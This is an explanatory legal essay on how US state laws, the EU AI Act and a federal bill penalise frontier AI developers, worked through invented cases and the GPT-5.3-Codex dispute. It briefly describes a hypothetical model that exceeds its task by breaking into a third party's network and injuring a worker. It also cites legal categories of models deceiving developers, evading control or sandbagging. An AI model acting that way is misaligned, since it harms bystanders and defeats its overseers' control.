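# Civil Liability for Catastrophic AI Risk and the Knowing-Violation Standard

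## How a frontier AI developer can be held liable

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that lets the state fine the largest developers for hiding a risk, failing to report a serious incident, or breaking their own published safety policy, which legislators call a frontier AI framework. The European Union has a law with comparable provisions, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. In some versions of such legislation, the size of the fine depends on whether the company knew of the breach and whether the breach created a material risk of catastrophe.

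The state laws address very large harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York and Illinois use the same figures.

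### One release, three kinds of case

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test. Months later, a customer uses the model to make a toxin, and twelve people fall ill.

The state can sue for a civil penalty, which is money a court orders a violator to pay the state. The state doesn't need a criminal conviction or a victim, so the company could owe the penalty even if all twelve people had stayed well. Under SB 53, only the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can bring the case. The penalty is meant to deter violations by making it cost more to skip the test than to run it. California has already sued OpenAI.

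The twelve can sue for damages, which is money to compensate for losses such as hospital bills or missed wages. They bring the case themselves and, unlike the state, have to prove that the company's conduct caused their illness. If that conduct was bad enough, a court can add punitive damages to punish the company. The frontier laws mostly leave these suits unchanged. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates no private right of action, so the twelve could not sue over a breach of the statute itself. It also leaves their rights under other law intact, and California's act has a similar clause.

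A prosecutor can bring criminal charges, but only under some other law, because neither the California act nor the New York act contains a criminal penalty for developers. If a company lied about a test, the obvious charge is fraud. A conviction can lead to a fine or, for an individual, prison, and it carries a public condemnation that a civil judgment does not.

The standard of proof also differs. A suit for a civil penalty or damages usually requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate standard that requires a high probability that the claim is true. California requires it before a court may award punitive damages.

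SB 53 uses both civil standards, but only in its whistleblower protections. An employee who alleges retaliation must show by a preponderance of the evidence that speaking up contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless. The section on civil penalties names no standard, and California's Evidence Code makes preponderance the default. If the emails make it about 70 percent likely that managers knew of the skipped test, that is enough for a civil finding that they knew, but far short of the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

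### The ladder of mental states

Liability often depends on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and lawyers roughly rank these states of mind by how culpable they are. Suppose, for example, that a rule forbids driving a van with defective brakes, and a baker makes her deliveries in one.

Strict liability is the lowest standard and requires no proof of knowledge, intent or carelessness. Under it, the baker has broken the rule even if a mechanic approved the van the day before.

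Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, comes next. The baker has not had the van serviced in four years. She doesn't know anything is wrong, but a careful owner would have found out.

Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For example, a baker is reckless if she has heard grinding for a week whenever she slows her delivery van, thinks the brakes may be failing, and keeps delivering bread.

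A knowing violation is a breach committed with awareness of the facts that make it a breach. A baker who drives off after her mechanic tells her that the brakes have failed knows about the failure rather than merely suspecting it. Whether she must also know that a rule forbids driving in that condition depends on the statute.

Willfulness is the highest level of fault. A driver acts willfully if she knows her brakes are faulty, knows the rule against driving with them, and drives anyway because the repair costs more than she wants to spend. "Willful" often means that the person knows the conduct is unlawful, but under some civil statutes recklessness is enough.

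Two doctrines complicate the fourth rung. If the baker is nearly certain what the mechanic's report says and leaves the envelope sealed, she is willfully blind, and courts often treat willful blindness as knowledge. If the report instead goes unread because she neglects her email, a court may find constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge that the law attributes to her because a reasonable owner would have had it. Constructive knowledge is much closer to negligence than its name suggests, because the plaintiff does not have to show that she suspected anything.

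The penalty clause in California's SB 53 contains no mental-state term. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty scaled to the severity of the violation and, on a literal reading, is liable even if no one at the company knew of the violation. New York's penalty clause works the same way. However, both acts excuse a false statement that the developer made reasonably and in good faith, and California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it.

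Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model only for an infringement that was intentional or negligent. According to a secondary summary, PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the federal FRONTIER Act bill would add prison terms for violations of emergency orders if they were willful, the highest level of fault, alongside civil penalties for other breaches.

### Which companies the laws cover

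The three state laws use the same two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally used a test based on what a company spent on computing but replaced it with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

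KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says "only a few" companies qualify as frontier developers for now, but the number is likely to rise quickly by 2030. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register in New York. Developers based elsewhere can still be covered, because New York's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a business does not become a developer by buying an ordinary AI application.

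The distinction between frontier developers and large frontier developers matters more for penalties than for duties. Every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that injures someone, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But California's civil penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, as does New York's main penalty clause. A startup that uses investors' money to train an enormous model but has little revenue therefore has these duties in California but faces no civil penalty under the state's clause if it ignores them.

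The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test.

### Why the laws rely on disclosure

California first tried a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and build in a full shutdown capability before they began training, and to undergo annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill that followed a year later dropped those requirements and kept mainly the publishing and reporting ones. New York also scaled back its bill. The 2025 text prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final version replaced that text with something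 close to California's law.

SB 53's findings explain why the California Legislature required disclosure. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The Legislature therefore made the practice mandatory, and it wanted the government to receive timely and accurate information about a fast-changing technology.

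Under a ban on unreasonable risk, a judge would have to decide what level of risk is unreasonable, which involves technical questions that experts disagree on. Under a disclosure law, the judge can often compare what the company promised with what it did, so a violation is much easier to prove. But a developer that writes its own standard can make violations less likely by promising little.

Legislators listed the subjects a framework must address and required a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly outside audit, but the auditor checks compliance and does not judge whether the framework was strict enough. California's legislators seem to have understood these limits. Their findings state that safety will also depend on developers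 taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but their act does not impose a general duty to take such care.

### Where each law stands

| Regime | Who can seek or impose a penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Attorney General | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State Attorney General; a state office for registration failures | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
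| Illinois SB 315 | State Attorney General | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines on their providers since August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | Bill only; in House committees |

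Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The state has since opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Only the Attorney General can enforce Illinois's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

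Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will operate their models there as well as everywhere else. That seems right as long as the laws survive. A December 2025 presidential order sought to limit "onerous and excessive" state AI laws, and in August KPMG could not yet tell whether it would be used against these three. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it.

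The FRONTIER Act could supply such a federal law. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in would enforce it, according to a summary from one of its sponsors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. The current bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so any revised version will probably have to be introduced again.

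### The four questions

A judge or lawyer can work through a case against a developer by asking a series of questions in a fixed order. If the answer to the first is no, the claim for a civil penalty fails. The second and third, on catastrophic risk and knowledge, apply differently in California and New York. Neither is a general condition of the penalty there, though a court could weigh both in judging how severe the violation was.

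1. Was there a duty, and did the company breach it? The invented developer put the outside test in its framework, the law required it to comply with its framework, and it released the model untested.
2. Did the breach create a catastrophic risk? Twelve people fell ill, far fewer than the 50 in the definition. But the definition concerns risk, so the judge has to consider what harm was foreseeable when the company released the model.
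3. Did the company know? Somebody decided to skip the test. That person may have been a junior engineer who told no one, or the chief executive.
4. What follows? The court has to fix any civil penalty, and the company may still face the twelve people's suit for damages and a prosecutor's charges.

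## Finding the duty and the breach

Larkfield, an invented company, trains frontier models and earned $2 billion last year, which makes it a large frontier developer under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In its framework, Larkfield promises that whenever it rates a model high-risk in cybersecurity, it will monitor customers' use of that model for misuse, starting on the day of release.

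On 1 March 2027 Larkfield releases a model with that rating. The monitoring system isn't ready and doesn't start until 31 March, so customers use the model for 30 days without monitoring. The safety report that Larkfield publishes on release day states that monitoring is in place, and the company leaves that statement on its website for all 30 days.

On 10 March Larkfield's engineers discover an accident. A customer had asked the model to test the customer's own network for weaknesses. The model instead broke into a supplier's network and started a conveyor belt, and a worker broke his wrist. The engineers stop the model within the hour. California gives Larkfield 15 days to report the accident, until 25 March. Larkfield files the report on 4 April, 10 days late.

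California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty on any one of four grounds listed in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement about risk, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

### Missing or incomplete documents

A large developer must publish its framework and, for each new or substantially modified model, a transparency report. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule.

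To win on this ground, the attorney general has to show either that the developer didn't publish or send a document that was due, or that the document left something out. The penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant" document, so a framework that omitted one of the ten subjects on the act's list would be a violation. Those subjects include how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

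The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that neither act explicitly requires any specific test. A framework with a thin paragraph under every heading could therefore be hard to challenge on this ground.

In its transparency report, every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can put all this in a system card, the technical document usually published with a new model. The report is due when the developer makes the model available to others, which doesn't include lending it to an outside tester.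 A model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report, but the internal-risk summaries must still cover it.

A developer accused of leaving something out can answer that it made a lawful redaction. The act allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Good faith is not a defense to an omission, because the act's good-faith exception covers only statements.

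Larkfield published both documents on time. The attorney general could still argue that the transparency report didn't comply, because it had to summarize the steps Larkfield took under its framework and it listed one Larkfield hadn't taken. That is a fair reading of the text, but it adds little to her case because the act separately bans false statements.

### False or misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview with the chief executive could violate it.

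The attorney general must prove that the developer made the statement, that it concerned one of these subjects, and that it was materially false or misleading. The act does not define "material". In other fields, such as securities law, courts usually ask whether the error would have mattered to a reasonable person making a decision. A customer choosing between two models, or an official assessing the risk of one, would probably care whether anyone was monitoring for hackers.

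A statement can mislead without being false. Suppose Larkfield had written that it "has built a misuse monitoring system for this model". The sentence might have been true on 1 March, when the system existed and was switched off, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the system was running.

The same section of the code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), contains the good-faith exception. It applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith requires that the speaker believed the statement, while reasonableness depends on the grounds for that belief.

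For example, suppose the employee who wrote Larkfield's report asked the head of engineering whether monitoring was on. He checked a dashboard and told her yes, but the dashboard was faulty. The exception probably protects Larkfield. Now suppose she copied the sentence from the previous model's report without asking anyone. She may have believed it, but she had no good reason to, so the exception doesn't protect Larkfield.

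California's attorney general does not have to prove that the company knew its statement was false. An honest but careless mistake is enough, which puts the standard close to negligence. The act has no rule on who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts usually place that burden on the party that claims an exception, which here is the company, and the company also has the emails and the witnesses.

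Larkfield's 30 days add a complication, because its statement might have been reasonable on 1 March but not on 5 March, if an engineer noticed that day that the monitor was off. The act leaves open whether a company makes a statement once, when it posts it, or keeps making it for as long as the page stays up. The attorney general would argue for the second reading, because people who visited the page on 20 March got the same false assurance as people who visited on the first day.

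### Late incident reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. Larkfield's engineers had already stopped the model, so the 24-hour rule probably didn't apply.

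The attorney general has to show that the event was a critical safety incident, when the developer discovered it, and that the developer missed the deadline. The first part can be difficult, because the act covers only four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
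- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions are narrow. If a thief copied the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer would have to report the theft under the first item only if someone was hurt. Larkfield's accident qualifies under the third item because of the broken wrist, and would not have qualified under that item if the conveyor belt had started in an empty warehouse.

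Larkfield can deny that it lost control of the model and blame the customer's vague instructions. The act doesn't define loss of control, so a court would have to decide whether a model that misreads its task is out of control or just follows instructions poorly. Larkfield can also dispute when the reporting period began. It might argue that its engineers saw only some strange network traffic on 10 March, and that nobody at the company learned about the injured worker until 20 March. The report would then have been due on 4 April and arrived on time.

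A developer that files a report late has no good-faith defense. It also gains little by arguing that it was still investigating, because it could have filed a short report first and amended it when it learned more.

Outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether a developer has reported an incident, because the act exempts these reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but without names. If a developer doesn't report an incident, any member of the public can report it to the office, and the act protects employees who work on these risks if they go to the attorney general.

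### Broken promises in the framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The attorney general must prove that the framework contained a promise, that the promise applied to the model in question, and that the developer didn't keep it. She doesn't have to prove that the promise was sensible. SB 53 doesn't require misuse monitoring, but Larkfield had a duty to monitor because it promised to in its framework.

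The duty and the breach are probably the easiest part of the case against Larkfield. The company itself rated the model high-risk and promised to monitor it, and its server logs show when monitoring began. The only arguments left are about wording. If the framework had promised monitoring without saying when it would begin, Larkfield could try to argue that 30 days was soon enough.

The good-faith exception does not cover this ground. Suppose Larkfield's managers honestly and reasonably misread their framework, thought they had a month to start monitoring, and told the public that they were in full compliance. Oddly, they would have a defense to the claim that they misstated their compliance, but the company would still be liable for not complying. A court could consider the honest mistake when judging how severe the violation was.

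One exception applies to all four grounds. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If Larkfield had supplied the model to the military under a contract that forbade monitoring its use, Larkfield would not owe California a penalty for not monitoring it.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied the four grounds and the good-faith exception nearly word for word. Neither state requires proof that a developer knowingly made a false statement. These provisions appear in the final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, and in the engrossed text of Illinois SB 315, the version that one chamber passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly.

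| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Must the state prove a false statement was knowing? | No | No | No |
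| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Power to add duties by regulation | No general power | Yes | No general power in the engrossed text |

The event that starts the clock may matter as much as the number of days allowed. In New York, the 72 hours can begin once the company has learned enough to conclude that an incident took place, even if nobody there has reached that conclusion. Suppose the customer emailed Larkfield on 10 March to complain that its model had hurt someone. Larkfield could try to argue in a California court that it hadn't confirmed the story until 20 March. In New York that argument would probably fail, and the report would be 22 days late. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law also uses the reasonable-belief test. A company that operates in all three states will need to meet the shorter deadline.

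An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations. It may consider new reporting requirements, such as providing follow-up information after an incident or sending frameworks directly to the state. A New York court may therefore enforce duties that aren't in the act today. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the main definitions in that state's act, but the Legislature has to pass them.

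The New York office also has more say over summaries of internal risk. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable schedule and notify the state. But New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, so employees may be less likely to tell the state about a breach that the company kept quiet.

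Illinois's main addition is a yearly outside audit, and skipping it is a fifth ground for penalizing a large developer. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Under the engrossed text, the auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It must report whether the developer substantially complied and describe any material departures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

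The Illinois requirement could greatly help the state's attorney general. In California, the attorney general may not learn that a monitor was off unless an employee reports it or an accident reveals it. In Illinois, an expert with access to the company's records will already have checked and recorded the answer, and the developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

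But Illinois's audits and framework duty don't start until 2028, too late to cover Larkfield's unmonitored month. The engrossed text doesn't delay its rules on false statements and incident reports, so the Illinois attorney general could probably still sue under those rules.

### Promises that the company can write and rewrite

Larkfield's promise was easy to enforce because it was specific. Suppose its framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards against misuse" for high-risk models. To prove a breach, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that 30 days without monitoring was inappropriate. Larkfield would call experts to testify that its other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, were enough. The court would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a judgment legislators tried to avoid by writing a disclosure law.

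Developers' lawyers therefore have a good reason to prefer vague language. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they’re graded against" and tend to drop their commitments when these get in the way of releasing a model. The group is an advocate and its examples are accusations, but companies plainly do write the standards they are judged by under the state laws.

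When a developer's promise is ambiguous rather than empty, a court has to choose a reading. SB 53 instructs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors treating an unclear promise as a real one. The developer would reply that courts often read penalty provisions narrowly so that people can know in advance what the law forbids. That argument is weaker than usual here because the developer wrote the promise and could have made it clear.

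A company can also change a promise before breaking it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it doesn't require advance notice or the state's approval. If Larkfield had seen on 27 February, two days before release, that its monitor wouldn't be ready, it could have deleted the promise, released the model on schedule, and told the public about the change as late as 29 March.

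The attorney general could respond that Larkfield's website still displayed the old promise until the company posted the new version, and that this display was a misleading statement about how the company manages risk. She could also argue that the act ties compliance to publication, so the published framework binds the company until it publishes another. The act doesn't settle either point. She could also challenge the justification, which would be a false statement if Larkfield wrote that monitoring had proved ineffective when the real reason was the release schedule.

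An amendment after the release would not have the same effect, because if Larkfield deleted the promise on 15 March, it would already have been in breach for two weeks.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, centered on unclear wording. The model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but still applied the label, "activating the associated safeguards". The label comes from OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) described the policy on 5 February as committing OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a model rated high-risk in any area the policy covers, and those safeguards must address that risk.

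Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken California's law. The dispute was about which safeguards a high cybersecurity rating required. The framework includes safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the rating required these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place before release.

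OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for long periods without human help.

If the attorney general sued over this, the claim that OpenAI broke its framework would depend on what the framework required. OpenAI's concession would help it show that its reading was possible, but a judge could still prefer The Midas Project's reading. If the judge did, and found that the safeguards were missing, OpenAI would be liable even if it had been sincere, because good faith is no defense to this claim.

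A claim that OpenAI made a misleading statement looks weaker. Although a reader could take "activating the associated safeguards" to include the misalignment safeguards, the same report explained OpenAI's narrower view. The good-faith exception also seems designed to protect a company that honestly adopts a plausible reading of an ambiguous policy.

It is harder to tell whether the clarification changed the framework. If the condition about autonomy was part of the framework from the start, OpenAI was only explaining it. If the condition was new, it narrowed the cases in which the safeguards apply, which looks like a material change. OpenAI would then have had 30 days to publish a revised framework with a justification, and a passage in one model's safety report might not meet that requirement.

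As far as is publicly known, no court or regulator has decided whether the allegation is correct. The same safeguards came up again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented those for large-scale internal use of its models.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Under the federal bill, whose text Rep. Trahan's office has posted, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and update them as necessary. A regulation that required misuse monitoring for models with dangerous cyber abilities would bind Larkfield even if the company had never promised to monitor for misuse.

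The bill sorts companies into three tiers. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill defines these incidents more broadly than the states do, because the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model would count even if nobody got hurt.

Large frontier developers would also need a framework, a yearly audit of their compliance with it, and registration with the Commerce Department. The bill defines them as companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would include some well-funded startups whose revenue is below the states' threshold.

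Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a second kind of outside review. A government-licensed organization would assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. It would have to report at least every six months. If it thought the safeguards were inadequate, the company would have 14 days to respond to its recommendations. No state currently requires anyone to check whether a framework is good enough.

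On false statements, though, the bill is more lenient than the state laws. It would forbid a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in its transparency report, and only on subjects the report must cover. The Justice Department would have to prove that Larkfield knew monitoring was off when it published the claim that monitoring was on. If an employee had copied an old sentence without checking it, Larkfield would be in breach in California but probably not under this provision. The bill has the same good-faith exception as the state laws, but it would seldom matter, because a company that knows its statement is false can hardly make it in good faith.

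Larkfield would still be liable under the bill for failing to monitor, because the duty to comply with its own framework has no knowledge requirement. Each day without monitoring would count as a separate violation, a rule that SB 53 does not have.

### Which state duties the bill would displace

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at.

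The bill would almost certainly preempt the states' requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, as well as Illinois's audit requirement. Its effect on the duty to comply with a framework is less clear. California could argue that this duty survives because the bill defines the transparency area as the disclosure of information, and complying with a framework by, for example, switching on a monitor discloses nothing. But the duty depends on a document that the state could no longer require anyone to publish, so the argument would probably fail or gain California very little.

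The word "new" could also cause litigation. A state might argue that it refers only to obligations created after the federal act, which would leave SB 53 intact. The sponsors clearly meant otherwise, but courts give a sponsor's summary much less weight than the text.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, meaning those that don't target AI developers. A ban on deceptive advertising that covers every business would still apply to Larkfield's claim about monitoring. States could also continue to protect minors, set rules for their own use of AI, and regulate businesses that deploy AI systems, as long as they didn't regulate how developers build, test or release models. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois might survive as well, since none of the three areas mentions retaliation against employees.

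A state attorney general who had opted in and sued under the federal act would have to pause the case if the US Attorney General later sued over the same violations.

If passed as written, the bill could also leave a period of months when California can no longer enforce its framework duty and the federal one has not yet begun. The federal duty would not begin until at least a year after enactment, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. The clause that displaces state law has no matching delay.

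## Deciding whether the breach created a catastrophic risk

Larkfield left customers' use of a high-risk model unmonitored for 30 days. It owes California a penalty whether or not it endangered anyone, but the amount depends on the violation's severity. A judge will probably treat a lapse that could have killed a hundred people as more severe than one that could only have embarrassed the company. At least one legislative draft went further and tied the size of the penalty to whether the violation created a catastrophic risk.

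The definition also helps determine what the rules on false statements and incident reports cover. Under the federal bill, the government could order a company to stop using a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. California and New York use the same definition, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a finding in one state should be useful in the other.

### How much harm counts

The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. But nothing in the text allows a court to combine casualties with property losses, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would miss both thresholds. The act also doesn't define "serious injury", which could matter in an outbreak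 where hundreds of people fall ill and most go home after one night in the hospital.

Property can be intangible, so erased records and stolen designs count, but lost share value does not. If a model wiped a bank's records, and the bank spent $300 million restoring them while its shares lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count.

Lost business is harder to classify. An attack that shut down a payment network for a day might cost shops $2 billion in sales without damaging anything they owned. The attorney general would have had a better argument for counting those sales under an earlier draft of SB 53. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that draft covered damage to "rights in money or property", which could include a right to be paid. It also set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at more than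 100 people.

All of the harm must arise from a single incident. Suppose a model, acting on its own, cheats 100,000 people out of $20,000 each. The total is $2 billion, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. The attorney general would argue that one model running one scheme is one incident. The act doesn't define "incident", and her argument gets weaker if the model committed the frauds over a year and while working for different customers.

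New York's original RAISE Act used a different threshold, called critical harm. In a version published by the New York State Legislature, critical harm began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and did not have to come from a single incident. California's threshold is lower for injuries, starting at 51 people, although Gluck calls it the higher of the two. When New York switched to California's definition, it extended coverage to events that hurt between 51 and 99 people but dropped harms that build up over many incidents.

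The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has proposed a model bill whose definition of catastrophic risk would also include significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Property damage | Single incident only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and final New York RAISE Act | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more people | At least $1 billion | No |
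| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 or more deaths, or 500 or more serious injuries | $1 billion or more | Apparently not |

### What the model has to do

Even a very large harm falls outside the definition unless the incident involves a frontier model doing one of three things.

The first is giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Ordinary explosives aren't on the list, so if a model helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 60 people, that would not count, however expert the help was.

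The second is acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Murder and theft depend on what the offender intended, and the act doesn't specify how a court should apply that to software. A judge might ask what a person who took the same steps with the same information must have intended. The original RAISE Act had the same problem over a wider range of conduct. It covered any crime in New York's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

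The requirement that no human be overseeing the model is a serious problem for the case against Larkfield. The company had promised to watch for customers misusing its model, and the most obvious misuse is a hacker directing the model step by step. That attack would fall outside this category, however much damage it did, because a human would have supervised it. The attorney general would have to focus on customers who might start the model on an attack and then leave it unsupervised.

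The third category is a model evading the control of its developer or user, even if it does nothing resembling a crime. A summary by the law firm Wiley limits this category to evasion that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", but neither state's definition contains that limit. The phrase comes from the separate definition of incidents that a company must report.

The FRONTIER Act, in the text posted by Rep. Trahan's office, adds cyber weapons to the first category, so a hacker's use of Larkfield's model to write destructive software could count even if the hacker supervised every step. The Act also replaces "expert-level" help in that category with help that "is not publicly available".

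Both states exclude three sources of risk. The first is information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, such as a toxin recipe printed in a textbook. A developer could try to stretch this exclusion by arguing that its model only collected facts from forty scattered papers. The attorney general would answer that a single set of instructions, with the mistakes corrected, isn't similar in form to forty papers. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, and the third is harm that involves other software and to which the model did not materially contribute.

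The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a company could create a catastrophic risk by storing an unreleased model where thieves can reach it.

### How much the model has to contribute

The risk must be that the company's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. For example, a terrorist who releases a pathogen is plainly the main cause of the deaths, but a model that solved the hardest step in making it has probably contributed materially, though it wouldn't have if it had only corrected the spelling in his notes.

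New York's legislators tried stricter wording for cases in which a person commits the final harmful act. In one early version, published by the New York State Legislature, such harm counted against the developer only if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". A later version, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means.

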